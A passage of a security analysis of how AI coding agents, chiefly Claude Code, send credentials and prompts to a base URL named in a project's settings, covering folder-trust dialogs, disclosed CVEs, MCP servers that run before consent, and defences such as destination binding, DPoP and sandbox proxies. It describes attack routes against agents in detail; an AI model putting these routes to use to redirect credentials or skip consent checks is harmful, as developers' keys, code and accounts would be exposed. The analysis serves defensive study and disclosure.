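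An attacker may also gain this kind of limited access by deceiving a user. Many developers who would refuse to run a stranger's program might paste in an endpoint address advertised as a faster or cheaper way to reach a model, because gateways are normal and an address doesn't look like code. Chen argues that an attacker who can persuade a user to type a harmful command could persuade them to type a worse one, but this argument is less convincing for an endpoint address.

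#### What a program running as the user still gains

The premise about programs that already run as the user is much stronger. Anthropic says Claude Code stores credentials on Linux in a file that only the user's account can access. A malicious program running under that account can therefore read the file. It can also copy the source code and run commands without using an agent.

On a Mac, Claude Code stores its credential in the system's Keychain when the Keychain is available. Depending on how the entry is protected, another program may have to get past a permission prompt to read it. A redirected Claude Code would fetch the credential as usual and send it to the new endpoint, so the redirect might save the attacker a step. But malware that can alter or imitate the user's programs probably has other ways to get the credential.

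Holmwood makes a better objection, that a trusted program may help an attacker avoid detection. Security software may flag an unknown program that searches the disk and contacts an unfamiliar server, yet ignore a developer tool that reads files and uses the network all day. Holmwood adds that an agent saves the attacker work, since it can summarise a victim's email on request and no one has to write a program to collect it. He built a working server for Claude Code's steering channel but didn't test whether security products would miss it. Attackers also misuse many other legitimate programs in this way, as the example of the Windows system folder shows. The objection gives companies good reason to watch where agents connect, but it describes a way to make an attack easier or less noticeable for someone who could already do the harm.

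A stolen credential can also outlast the attacker's access to the machine. Backslash Security found that the token from a normal Claude Code login lets its holder use models, read the account profile, upload files and open Claude Code sessions as the user. The token has a fifth permission concerning MCP servers, but Backslash Security couldn't establish what it allows. The token can't create new API keys, which limits the damage. But because it is a bearer credential, someone could still use a copy elsewhere after the developer's computer was reinstalled.

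This objection is weaker than it seems for a program running as the user, because that program could already have copied the token from disk and used it elsewhere. It matters far more for the support engineer with the web form, who could not read the token before the redirect.

#### What counts as a vulnerability

Chen's requirement that the attacker must gain something is reasonable, since without it every program that reads a configuration file would be vulnerable. But whether a redirect is a vulnerability also depends on how the attacker reached the setting, so the answer can differ for the same variable. When Claude Code applied a base URL from a repository before asking the user to trust the folder, the flaw received a CVE number. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-3758* (2026) rates it 7.5 and describes it as exploitable over a network. A report about setting ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL in the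 shell was marked "Informative". These decisions are consistent because the repository's author starts outside the developer's account, unlike someone who can already set variables in the developer's shell.

Anthropic rejected a report about repositories in scripted mode for a different reason. According to Santilli's *The Repository That Steals Your API Key*, the company said that the behaviour is documented and that users are responsible for using the mode only in repositories they trust. That reason depends on what the user has agreed to, not on prior control of the machine.

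A vendor may still have reason to change a behavior that it doesn't consider a vulnerability. Anthropic closed Holmwood's report because the attack required running code locally. A few weeks later, Kaplan (2026) reported in *All Your Claude Are Belong To Us* that newer versions accepted only Anthropic's own hosts for that connection, although someone who controlled the machine could still bypass the check.

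### Why a client can't protect itself from its own user account

Browser makers would predict Kaplan's result. The Chromium project holds that no application can defend itself against someone who can run software under the user's account, because that person can change environment variables and configuration files, read the user's data and modify the program. Any endpoint check in an agent runs under that same account, so a malicious program could alter the check, add its own server to a list of approved hosts, or replace the agent with a copy that has no check. The program could not change managed settings in a protected system directory, but a modified agent could ignore them.

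Backslash Security proposes that Claude Code ask the user before it sends a credential to any address other than the default, and that the prompt name the address. It concedes that this wouldn't stop someone who already controls the environment. A malicious program could forge the record of the user's answer, for example. But the prompt could stop the support engineer or a repository contributor if someone is there to read it. In an automated build, nobody is there to answer, so the tool would have to refuse the address unless someone had approved it in advance, in a place the attacker can't write to.

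Limits enforced on the provider's servers hold even if the client is compromised. Backslash Security tried a Claude Code automation token at the endpoint for managing an account's API keys, and Anthropic's server rejected it. Malware on the developer's machine can steal that token but can't make the server accept it at that endpoint.

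## What trusting a project folder consents to

Folder trust is a tool's record that the user has agreed to work in a folder and load its settings. Claude Code asks for this agreement when the user starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't trusted. Backslash Security found that Claude Code stores the answer in a file in the user's home directory, as a flag beside the folder's path. The record contains nothing about the folder's contents at the time.

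A flaw that let a project's base URL take effect before the user had answered the trust prompt received a CVE number, but Anthropic regards it as normal operation when the same URL takes effect after the user accepts. Because the distinction depends on the user's acceptance, it matters what the user agrees to by accepting.

### Four decisions in one answer

A developer who opens an unfamiliar project may have four things to decide:

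- whether the agent may read the files and send them to the model
- whether it may run commands that the project defines
- whether it may start the project's MCP servers
- whether it may send a credential to an address that the project names

Someone evaluating a library from the internet would probably let the tool read the project's files, but not run its commands or start its MCP servers. Those last two carry much the same risk, because a local MCP server is a program that runs with the user's full privileges. According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a malicious server can do its damage as it starts, before the model calls any of its tools.

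Sending a credential is easier to overlook because it doesn't start a program on the developer's machine and the request looks like any other. Deleting the folder afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure. The server that receives the credential can also return tool calls.

A tool can offer something between full trust and refusal. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, when the user hasn't trusted a folder, Gemini CLI ignores the project's .env files, which hold environment variables, connects to no MCP servers, loads no custom commands, and asks before every tool call, even if the user has turned on auto-approval everywhere else. Trusting the folder lifts all these restrictions at once, but a user who only wants help reading the code can get it without trusting the folder.

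Claude Code has no restricted mode, and Backslash Security found that declining the trust dialog closes the program. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes this as "no middle ground" and compares it with VS Code's restricted mode, which disables tasks and debugging. A developer who wants Claude Code to read a stranger's project has to accept everything else that trusting the folder covers.

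Anthropic says that Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for MCP servers defined in a project's .mcp.json file. But the project's settings file can approve these servers in advance, and Anthropic documents that this approval takes effect once the user has trusted the folder.

### Three flaws in Claude Code

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws they reported to Anthropic for Check Point Research. Each flaw let a project's settings file make Claude Code do something the user had not knowingly agreed to.

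The researchers began with hooks, then a recent feature. They wrote a project settings file with a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. When they accepted Claude Code's trust dialog, the calculator opened at once. They had expected another prompt, because Claude Code asked before it ran an ordinary shell command, and the dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission". The question in the dialog was "Do you trust the files in this folder?". The advisory text in Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* acknowledges that this did not properly explain that files could run without further confirmation. Claude Code therefore did more than the user had agreed to. Anthropic fixed this with a clearer warning.

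After the warning was made clearer, Donenfeld and Vanunu found a way to run commands without any consent, using two settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance. Teams use these settings so that everyone who clones a repository gets the same tools without setting them up. A hostile repository could both define a server and approve it. When the researchers started Claude Code in such a repository, the calculator opened before they had answered the trust dialog. This flaw is CVE-2025-59536, and Adversa AI lists 1.0.111 as the version that fixed it. Claude Code now waits for the user's approval before it starts these servers.

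The researchers found the base URL flaw while studying Claude Code's traffic. They had set the base URL to a proxy on their own machine and saw several requests go through it before they responded to the trust dialog. The requests included file names and recent commit messages from the repository, and every request carried their full API key. A project's settings file could set the same variable, so anyone who opened a stranger's repository could have sent all this to the stranger's server. The flaw, CVE-2026-21852, affected versions before 2.0.65. Since the fix, Claude Code sends no API requests until the user accepts the dialog.

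| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Advisory or CVE published | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks ran after a vague prompt | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 | The wording of the dialog |
| MCP servers started before consent (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | When the servers start |
| A project's base URL received the API key before consent (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | When API requests begin |

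GCVE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) lists two official severity scores for the base URL flaw, 5.3 out of 10 from the original advisory and 7.5 from NVD. The scores use different versions of the scoring system, but the advisory also rates the loss of confidentiality as low, while NVD rates it as high. NVD's rating seems more accurate because the flaw exposes a working API key. On the day of publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

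Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two more flaws that let a project run code before the user had answered the dialog. Anthropic had patched both by 16 December 2025. Adversa AI lists another from March 2026, CVE-2026-33068, which let a project skip the dialog by requesting Claude Code's most permissive mode. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.53.

With the fixes for the MCP and base URL flaws, the project's setting still works, but only after the user answers the prompt. Adversa AI's summary of the base URL fix instead lists the setting as blocked in project files since 2.0.65. That conflicts with Donenfeld and Vanunu's account and with tests that Backslash Security ran on much later versions.

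### What happens after the user accepts

Backslash Security, a security vendor, has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but it describes its method in enough detail for others to repeat. It planted a recognisable fake token, ran ordinary Claude Code commands and looked for the token at a server it controlled. Between 8 and 27 July 2026 it sampled six builds, from 2.1.152 to 2.1.220, and all six sent the token to a custom base URL.

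The testers ran the interactive test of project settings on version 2.1.220. They put their server's address only in the project's settings file and accepted the trust dialog. Three model requests then reached the server with the sign-in credential attached. In a control run, they set the address in the shell instead, and the requests reached a second server. This confirmed that the session was working normally.

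Claude Code treats a folder as trusted if the user has ever trusted any folder above it, so the trust dialog doesn't appear when the user opens a new clone inside a trusted parent folder or reopens a trusted folder. The trust record has no field for the contents of the settings file, so Claude Code has nothing to compare a changed file with.

The worst case of inheritance would be a trusted home directory, which would cover nearly every repository a developer has. The testers' machine had one. Anthropic, however, says that when a user starts Claude Code directly in the home directory, their acceptance lasts only for that session and isn't written to disk. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, although an older version may have saved the acceptance permanently. Either way, a developer who once accepted the dialog in a general folder for all their projects has much the same problem.

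Scripted mode shows no dialog. The testers ran Claude Code in an isolated container, in a folder where it had never run, with no base URL in the environment. It still sent the credential to the address in the project's file. They first saw this on build 2.1.7, older than any of the six sampled builds, and again on 2.1.220.

Tests on six builds support the general finding that Claude Code sends its credential to a custom address, but the interactive test of a project file used only one build. The claim that edited settings bring no new dialog is based partly on the format of the trust record. In scripted mode, setting an API key stopped Claude Code from sending the sign-in credential, but in two interactive runs it still sent the credential. The testers couldn't explain this difference, and they warn readers not to rely on an API key for protection.

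According to Backslash Security, Anthropic's reasons for the "Informative" rating concern addresses set in the shell. Backslash Security asked Anthropic separately about settings that change after a user trusts a folder, and had not received an answer when it published its findings in August.

The behaviour has probably not changed since. In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the dialog as appearing when a user starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't trusted, and did not mention asking again when the settings change. Anthropic has tightened folder trust elsewhere. According to its release notes, the code review command /ultrareview has checked folder trust before running Git since 30 October. Since 6 November, a directory that the user adds to a session has needed its own acceptance before Claude Code registers plugin marketplaces from it. The release notes from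 then to 10 November mention no new prompt for a project's base URL.

### Four cases

Suppose a repository's settings file sets the base URL to an attacker's address, the developer has a saved credential, and no managed settings override the address. What the attacker receives depends on the version of Claude Code, the folder's history, and how the developer runs the tool.

| Case | Does Claude Code ask first? | What it sends to the attacker's address | When |
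|---|---|---|---|
| New folder, version before 2.0.65 | It asks, but too late | The API key, file names and recent commit messages, then the whole conversation if the user accepts | From startup, while the dialog is still open |
| New folder, version 2.0.65 or later | Yes | Nothing if the user declines; the credential and the conversation if the user accepts | From the first request after acceptance |
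| Trusted folder whose settings later change | No | The credential and the conversation | From the next launch, or from the next request in a running session |
| Scripted run | No | The credential, the task and whatever the agent reads | From the first request |

For a new folder, the fix in 2.0.65 protects users who decline the trust prompt. Before the fix, they lost their API key whatever they answered. Users who accept still lose the key, a few seconds later than before. The testers at Backslash Security think most people accept for a repository they have just cloned. That is a guess, but a plausible one, because people usually clone a repository intending to open it.

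The trusted folder is the more worrying case for a team, because the developer gets no chance to decline the new address. It can arrive in a merged pull request weeks after the developer accepted the dialog. The entry about a running session is based on Anthropic's statement that Claude Code applies changed variables when the file changes. Backslash Security's published tests don't cover this case, so the new address might not take effect until the next launch. A new clone inside a trusted parent folder also belongs in this row, even though the developer has never seen that repository.

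Immersive Labs gives the example of an open-source maintainer who marks their own repository as trusted. Months later, the project has become popular, and the maintainer uses Claude Code to review pull requests from strangers. When the maintainer switches to a stranger's branch, the folder contains the stranger's files, but its path is the same, so Claude Code still treats it as trusted.

The change to the settings may also come from inside the session. Adversa AI describes a later finding called SymJack. After the user has accepted the dialog, a disguised file copy writes to the settings through a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. A developer who inspected the settings before accepting would have found nothing wrong.

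Scripted runs are common in automated builds, where the credentials are often valuable. Adversa AI demonstrated the problem with an MCP server on GitHub Actions. Anthropic's official action for Claude Code approves a project's MCP servers automatically, so a branch needed only a file defining one. Seconds after the job started, the researchers' collector received all of the job's environment variables, including a secret they had planted. The test did not cover the base URL, but the starting conditions are the same, since anyone who can get a workflow to run on their branch can supply the settings and no one is present to refuse them.

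A tool that shows no trust dialog can still ignore parts of the project file. Anthropic says that Claude Code ignores any plugin marketplace (a source of add-ons) listed in a repository's settings if the user hasn't trusted the folder, even in a scripted run. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's security page, scripted runs with the --worktree option also went ahead only if the user had already trusted the directory. Claude Code could likewise ignore a project's base URL in folders the user hasn't trusted.

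### Whether other tools have the same problem

Adversa AI published *TrustFall* in May 2026 after testing Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four started a project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepted the folder, and all four preselected acceptance, so pressing Enter was enough. Gemini CLI's dialog included a warning about MCP servers and listed them by name, while Cursor's included a warning but no list. The dialogs in Claude Code and Copilot CLI mentioned only trusting the folder.

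Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog was more informative. It included a warning that the project's .mcp.json file could run code, and it let the user continue with MCP servers disabled. The replacement reads: "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" Anthropic had added a more explicit warning in response to the hooks flaw, and a later redesign removed much of it. Fixes that consist of wording are easy to lose this way because shortening a dialog doesn't cause any test to fail.

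Anthropic declined the *TrustFall* report. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic's position is that users who accept the dialog consent to the project's full configuration. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because code ran before the dialog, whereas code that runs afterwards is covered by the user's consent. Adversa AI, which sells security services, doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to draw the line there but argues that users don't know what they are consenting to. Its communications adviser, Serge Malenkovich, told SecurityWeek that the problem is "a convention shared across agentic coding CLIs" and not specific to Claude Code.

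That is well supported for MCP servers, but *TrustFall* did not test whether the other three tools would send a credential to an address in a project file. Codex treats the two differently. Datadog Security Labs found that once a user trusts a project, Codex starts processes that the project defines as MCP servers, before the user has typed a prompt. But Codex ignores endpoint addresses in project files, so a trusted project cannot set where model requests go.

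This combination protects a developer from a colleague's mistaken gateway address and from an attacker who changes only that address. It protects much less against a repository whose other contents are also hostile, because an MCP server running outside the sandbox could probably read the saved credential from disk. Separating the decision about the address from the other decisions therefore works best if the tool also asks separately about the project's programs.

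In Datadog Security Labs' test of Claude Code, an environment variable in the project's settings changed where the tool looked for Git, so its routine Git checks ran a program from the repository instead. A user who looked through the project for suspicious hooks and MCP servers could easily have missed the variable, because it doesn't look like a command. The tests used Codex 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 on a Mac. Of the routes to execution they compared, only command hooks had a second review after the user accepted the project.

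There is little evidence about credentials in Cursor. Backslash Security says Cursor has an analogous gap through a committed .vscode/settings.json file, which it says a separate disclosure covered, but it gives no versions or test results with this claim. That isn't enough to tell whether the credential is sent before or after the user trusts the folder.

A different Cursor flaw is better documented. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security found it in a feature that gives the agent a separate copy of the working files. The feature ran a setup command from a file in the repository before asking about trust, and ran it outside the sandbox even when the user had turned the sandbox on. Manifold reported this on 20 July 2026, and three days later Cursor released a build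 that ran the command only after the trust prompt. Manifold says the command still ran outside the sandbox.

Cursor closed the report as informative and published no advisory to alert users of older builds that they should update. By Manifold's account, Cursor's reasons were that the user has to clone or open a hostile repository and that the report had not shown a way around workspace trust. The first reason is weak, because coding agents are meant to open repositories, and the same condition applied to CVE-2025-64109, an earlier Cursor flaw with a severity of 8.8. The second is odd because the command ran before the trust prompt.

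On 1 September, Rosales published GitSpawn, a set of eight code-execution findings in seven coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. All eight used Git's own configuration, according to grith, which sells a security proxy for such agents. A setting in a repository's local Git configuration can name a program for Git to run when it checks which files have changed, and agents run this check often. An ordinary clone doesn't copy that configuration, so the attacker has to deliver the folder another way, such as in an archive.

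grith tried such a folder with Git 2.43.0. The program ran under Git's standard settings, and it also ran with a protection that Git introduced in 2022. Overriding the setting with a blank value stopped it, and Claude Code now does this on every Git call. Even a trust dialog that listed all of the agent's own hooks and MCP servers would have missed this program, because the instruction to run it is in Git's configuration.

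These findings are good evidence that coding agents in general let a folder's contents run programs with little or no specific consent. There is also strong evidence that Claude Code lets the folder choose where a credential goes, but this is unproven for Cursor and false for Codex's project files.

### Whether one acceptance should cover later changes

Anthropic's position makes sense for most of what a project file contains. Donenfeld and Vanunu agree that teams have good reason to share settings through the repository. If every merged change made the dialog reappear, developers would soon accept it without reading it. They already approve the great majority of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic has been trying to reduce the number of prompts for some time, and its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents sandboxing as a way to do so.

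A better argument for a single acceptance is that other files in the repository can also carry an attack. A developer who trusts a project will usually let the agent run its tests, and anyone who can commit a new base URL can also commit a malicious test. Asking for trust again whenever a test changes would make the tools unusable. On this view, the developer is trusting the people who can commit to the project, and a prompt about one line of a settings file would leave an attacker many other routes.

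But those other routes have obstacles. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user has to approve a test run. In Codex's default sandbox, a hostile test typically can't open a network connection. A reviewer may ask the agent only to read the code, in which case the test never runs. A new base URL avoids these obstacles because Claude Code sends the credential with its first request.

The argument also assumes that everything in the folder comes from people the developer has chosen to trust, but maintainers routinely review pull requests from strangers. Code review helps less than it might because, as Donenfeld and Vanunu observe, developers regard configuration files as metadata and rarely examine them as closely as code.

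Users cannot have considered an address that was not in the folder when they accepted the dialog. Even if it had been there, the current dialog would not have drawn their attention to it, because it covers Claude Code's ability to "read, edit, and execute files here". A login token is not one of those files, and a reasonable person would not read that sentence as permission to send the token to a stranger.

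Prompt fatigue is a good reason not to ask again about every change, but a weak reason not to ask about a new endpoint address. Most projects never set one, and those that do seldom change it. If the prompt appeared only when a project's settings would send the developer's credential to a new address, many developers would never see it, so they would have little chance to get used to dismissing it.

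Both companies already make exceptions of this kind. According to Adversa AI, when a project's settings request Claude Code's most permissive mode, the user gets a second, red warning with "No, exit" preselected. After the user first trusts a project's hook files, Codex records a hash, a short fingerprint of their contents, which makes later changes detectable. Anthropic has also addressed a problem in plugin marketplaces that resembles the base URL problem. Anthropic says that before version 2.1.228, Claude Code could combine an address from one settings file with headers, which may contain a credential, from another. It now takes the whole entry from a single file.

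One acceptance can therefore reasonably cover later changes to most shared settings, but it shouldn't cover a new destination for the user's credential. Asking again would create little extra work for a team, since each developer would answer one more prompt when the team moved its gateway.

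## Binding a credential to its destination

Anyone who holds a bearer credential can use it, so sending it to the wrong address even once can let someone steal it. Correcting the address afterwards doesn't undo the theft, because the stolen copy works until it expires or someone revokes it.

### What a stolen credential permits

An API key is a long-lived string that a developer creates in a provider's console, and the provider bills its use to the developer's account. A developer gets a sign-in token by logging in through a browser, often with a subscription. Claude Code also accepts an automation token, meant for jobs such as automated builds, where nobody is present to log in.

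Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen Anthropic API key could give an attacker access to a workspace's uploaded files, in addition to letting them run models at the owner's expense. Anthropic groups keys into workspaces, and a file uploaded with one key belongs to the whole workspace. The API blocked downloads of uploaded files but allowed downloads of files created by the model's code execution tool. The researchers therefore asked the model for a copy of an uploaded file and downloaded the identical copy.

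Researchers concluded that any key in a workspace gives access to every file there, including those that colleagues uploaded with other keys. A thief could also delete files or fill the 100 GB storage quota. A redirect on one developer's machine can therefore expose the whole team's files, though a team that stores nothing in its workspace would lose mostly money.

According to Backslash Security, Claude Code asks for permission to create API keys at sign-in, but Anthropic doesn't grant it, so the sign-in token can't create them. This matters because a thief who could create a key would probably keep access after the user revoked the token. The testers read the permissions off the token and never replayed it, so what each permission allows in practice is partly a guess from its name.

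Backslash Security replayed an automation token, and Anthropic's server accepted it for listing the available models but not for managing API keys. Backslash Security recommends this token for automated builds because a redirected job then exposes less access. The advice is sensible, but the server's refusal to let the token manage keys is weak evidence for it, since the sign-in token can't create API keys either. The benefit more likely comes from other permissions that the automation token lacks, which Backslash Security doesn't list.

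| Credential | What a thief could do | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API key | Run models at the owner's expense; read, add and delete files in the workspace | The workspace's boundary; any spending limit on the account |
| Claude Code sign-in token | Run models, read the account profile, upload files and open Claude Code sessions as the user | No permission to create API keys |
| Claude Code automation token | List models and, presumably, run them | Anthropic's server refuses it for managing API keys |

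### A rule about where a credential may go

Destination binding is a rule that a credential may be sent only to the hosts it was issued for. Browsers have long applied such a rule to cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in to a website. For example, a browser sends a bank's cookie only to the bank.

Claude Code doesn't tie its credential to an address in this way. With destination binding, it would store a list of permitted hosts with each credential and check the list before sending anything. In the earlier example of the client's repository, the company gateway's token would have gone to gateway.example.com and never to client.example.com.

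Three other common protections are worth having but don't stop the first disclosure. Limited permissions reduce what a thief can do with a token. A short lifetime reduces how long the thief can use it, but the token still works until it expires, and the tool will send the next one too while the redirect remains in place. Secure storage, such as the macOS Keychain, protects a credential from other programs on the machine, but the tool still has to retrieve the credential and send it.

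Strict binding would also block the use of a claude.ai login through a gateway, which Anthropic supports. A tool could allow this by letting the user add the gateway's host to the list for that credential. The user would then see the host name and approve sending the credential there, which doesn't happen when they accept a project folder.

A tool also needs a rule for hosts that aren't on the list. It can remove the credential and send the rest of the request, or it can send nothing. Removing the credential prevents its theft, but the attacker's server still receives the source code in the prompt.

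### Tokens that a thief can't use

A client-side check works only in clients that implement it. Providers can add a second protection by issuing tokens that a thief cannot use. Three standards do this for OAuth, the framework behind most browser logins, in which an authorisation server issues tokens and other servers accept them.

RFC 8707, *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (2020), lets a client state which service it wants a token for. The authorisation server can then restrict the token to that service, known as the token's audience, and other services should reject it. This stops a dishonest service from using a token it legitimately received from a user to access other services.

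On its own, audience restriction does little against a redirect, because the stolen token's audience is the real provider, which is where the attacker wants to use it. It would help if the client requested a new token for the address it was about to contact, because the authorisation server could refuse to issue one for a host it didn't recognise.

RFC 8705 (2020) ties a token to a certificate through mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS only the server proves its identity, but in mutual TLS the client also presents a certificate and signs the opening exchange of the connection with its private key. The provider accepts the token only on a connection where the client has proved that it holds the private key for the token's certificate. An attacker who receives the token doesn't have that key, and can't reuse the client's signature because the signature covers the exchange with the attacker's own server.

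RFC 9449 (2023) defines DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), which does something similar inside the HTTP request. The client generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The authorisation server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the client sends a signed statement, called a proof, that contains the request's method and URL, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.

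Suppose a tool uses DPoP and a repository changes its base URL from api.provider.example to attacker.example. The next request would go as follows:

1. The tool signs a proof for a POST request to https://attacker.example/v1/messages, since that is the address in its settings.
2. It sends the proof, the token and the prompt to the attacker's server.
3. The attacker forwards the token and the proof to https://api.provider.example/v1/messages.
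4. The provider checks the signature, which is valid, and the key, which matches the token. It then compares the URL in the proof with the URL of the request it received. They differ, so it rejects the request.

The attacker can't correct the URL without invalidating the signature, and can't sign a new proof without the private key, which never left the developer's machine. But the attacker received the prompt in step 2 and can read it. DPoP doesn't authenticate replies, so the attacker can also still send back tool calls. The attacker can't forward the request to the real model at the developer's expense, however, and would need another account to produce believable answers.

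DPoP fails if an attacker reroutes a request without changing its URL. An attacker who controls the tool's proxy and certificate settings can decrypt a request that the tool has correctly addressed to the provider. Because the proof contains the right URL and doesn't cover the request body, the attacker can forward the request once, even with a different prompt. A certificate-bound token would resist this attack, since the client's signature applies only to its connection with the attacker's proxy.

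The table shows what an attacker gains when someone changes the base URL. In every row the attacker's server also receives the prompt.

| Protection | What else the attacker's server receives | Can the attacker use it at the real provider? |
|---|---|---|
| None | The API key or token | Yes |
| Audience restriction (RFC 8707) | The token | Yes, if the provider is its audience |
| Certificate-bound token (RFC 8705) | The token | No |
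| DPoP (RFC 9449) | The token and a proof for the wrong URL | No |
| Destination binding that only removes the credential | Nothing | No |

### What current tools use

API keys are bearer credentials by design. Backslash Security's replay test is good evidence that Claude Code's automation token is one too, since Anthropic's server accepted a copy. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to document DPoP or certificate-bound tokens for its coding tool's model requests. Claude Code can present a client certificate, which some company networks require, but the certificate identifies the computer to the network's own servers and doesn't tie Anthropic's token to that computer.

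Audience restriction is more common on connections to MCP servers. The June 2025 Model Context Protocol specification requires clients that use OAuth to name the server they want a token for, and servers to reject tokens not issued for them. This suits MCP because an agent may connect to many servers, one of which may be malicious. Some agents may not follow the requirement, though, and it doesn't cover the model channel.

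Amazon's request signing is the closest thing to DPoP that many developers already have. A client with ordinary AWS credentials keeps its secret key and sends a signature that covers the host name and a hash of the body. If an attacker redirects a developer's signed requests for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, the signature covers the attacker's host name, so Amazon should reject the request if the attacker forwards it. Amazon also offers bearer API keys for Bedrock, which are easier to set up but lack this protection.

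Gateways may partly explain why model providers haven't gone further. A gateway with its own provider key would still work under either standard, but one that forwards the developer's own token can't forward a DPoP proof with it, for the same reason that the attacker couldn't, and can't pass on a client certificate. A provider that adopted either standard would have to stop supporting the token-forwarding gateways that customers use now, or keep accepting bearer credentials as well.

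### Keeping the key outside the sandbox

A proxy can bind a credential to its destination without changes to the agent or the provider. Anthropic recommends running the proxy outside the agent's security boundary and having it add the credential to outgoing requests. The agent never holds the real credential, and the proxy can restrict where requests go and log them.

Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in isolated virtual machines, has such a proxy. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the developer stores a key on the host computer, normally in the operating system's keychain, and the agent receives only a placeholder. When the agent sends a request, the proxy on the host computer intercepts it and replaces the placeholder with the real key if the destination is one of the hosts listed for that key. Docker's built-in list has four hosts for an OpenAI key, including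 api.openai.com and chatgpt.com, and one for a key to Groq, another model provider.

If a repository changes the base URL inside this sandbox, the attacker's server should receive the placeholder, which is worthless. The server may also receive the prompt, depending on the sandbox's network rules. If the user hasn't approved a credential, Docker's proxy withholds it and removes the authentication headers, but the rest of the request can still go out if the network rules permit it.

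A proxy that adds a key to HTTPS requests needs the sandbox to accept its certificates. Anthropic describes a simpler method for Claude Code, which is to set the base URL to the proxy's address. This method covers only requests to the model. It also makes the agent depend on the setting that an attacker would change, although changing it would not expose the key, because the agent does not hold it.

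The proxy prevents the agent from copying a key but not from using it. Hostile code in the sandbox can send its own requests through the proxy and run up charges while the sandbox is running. Docker's support for SSH keys, which developers use to reach Git repositories, has the same limit. Programs in the sandbox can't read the private key, but they can request signatures from the host. This is still much better than having the key stolen, because the attacker loses access when the sandbox stops.

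A service's reply can also contain the key, for instance if an error message repeats the request's headers. For credentials that Docker calls custom secrets, the proxy searches replies for the real value and masks it. Docker warns that the proxy doesn't recognise every form a service might return, such as a key split across two fields.

### Docker recorded the approved hosts but didn't check them

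Docker Sandboxes also runs agents from third-party kits, which are packaged configurations that a developer downloads. A kit lists the credentials it needs and the hosts that should receive them. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, Docker has asked the developer to approve that list and has saved the answer.

Peyton Kennedy found that the proxy never used the saved hosts. In Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, he describes how a kit could obtain one legitimate approval and then, after an update, send the developer's real key to an attacker. Docker likewise states that the product recorded approved destinations but did not enforce them for third-party kits, in a description reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026).

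The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes a test in which Kennedy approved a kit whose only destination was api.anthropic.com, then replaced it with a version that pointed to a test server on his own machine. When he next created a sandbox, Docker showed no prompt, and the proxy sent a dummy key to the test server. The proxy had checked only that an approval existed for the service called "anthropic", and had taken the destination from the new version of the kit.

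The approval remained in effect after the sandbox was deleted. The log recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it, so a developer reading the log would have found nothing odd. The new version could also add its server to the sandbox's list of permitted hosts without a prompt, which removed the other obstacle.

Claude Code's folder trust record contains nothing about the project's settings. Docker did record the information it needed but didn't use it when making its decision.

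Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026, and nobody had reported an attack by the following day. Kennedy tested one of thirteen built-in integrations that share the same code, so the flaw probably affected the others, but he didn't demonstrate that. Docker rates the severity at 5.6 out of 10. Kennedy rates it at 6.9 on the same scale because he counts harm to the account that the stolen key opens. Leaving that harm out seems wrong for a flaw whose whole effect is to give away keys. According to Kennedy, a typical developer's GitHub token can write to all of that developer's repositories.

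Docker's current documentation describes the desirable behaviour. The proxy can send a key only to saved hosts, and a kit that requests more hosts triggers a new prompt. If nobody is there to answer, as in an automated build, the sandbox starts without the credential. Claude Code's scripted mode, by contrast, still sends the credential when a project file changes the address.

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists two other flaws in the same proxy under 8 October 2026. In one of them, CVE-2026-105570, the proxy used a case-sensitive comparison of host names to decide whether to mask login tokens, although the network ignores case in host names. Code in the sandbox could therefore reach the real login server by using different capitalization, and if the user completed the login, the real tokens came back unmasked.

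In CVE-2026-105452, hostile code could add its own credential to a request in a second header, and the proxy forwarded both credentials. Some services would then treat the request as coming from the attacker's account, where the attacker might read the data sent in the request. Restricting the user's key to approved hosts doesn't prevent this, because the request goes to an approved host.

### LiteLLM let the requester choose where the key went

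A gateway should also bind the provider's key to its destination, sending it only to the provider regardless of what a developer requests. However, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, let any authenticated user direct one of its outgoing requests to a host of their choice, with the operator's stored key attached.

LiteLLM accepts routing options in the body of a request, including the provider's base URL. A user may have a good reason to supply both their own address and their own key, but combining a user's address with the operator's key is dangerous. Claude Code can similarly combine a project's address with a user's token. LiteLLM tried to prevent this with a list of forbidden options. The maintainers explain in an advisory, quoted in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), that the list missed some sensitive options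 and that the check didn't look inside nested fields.

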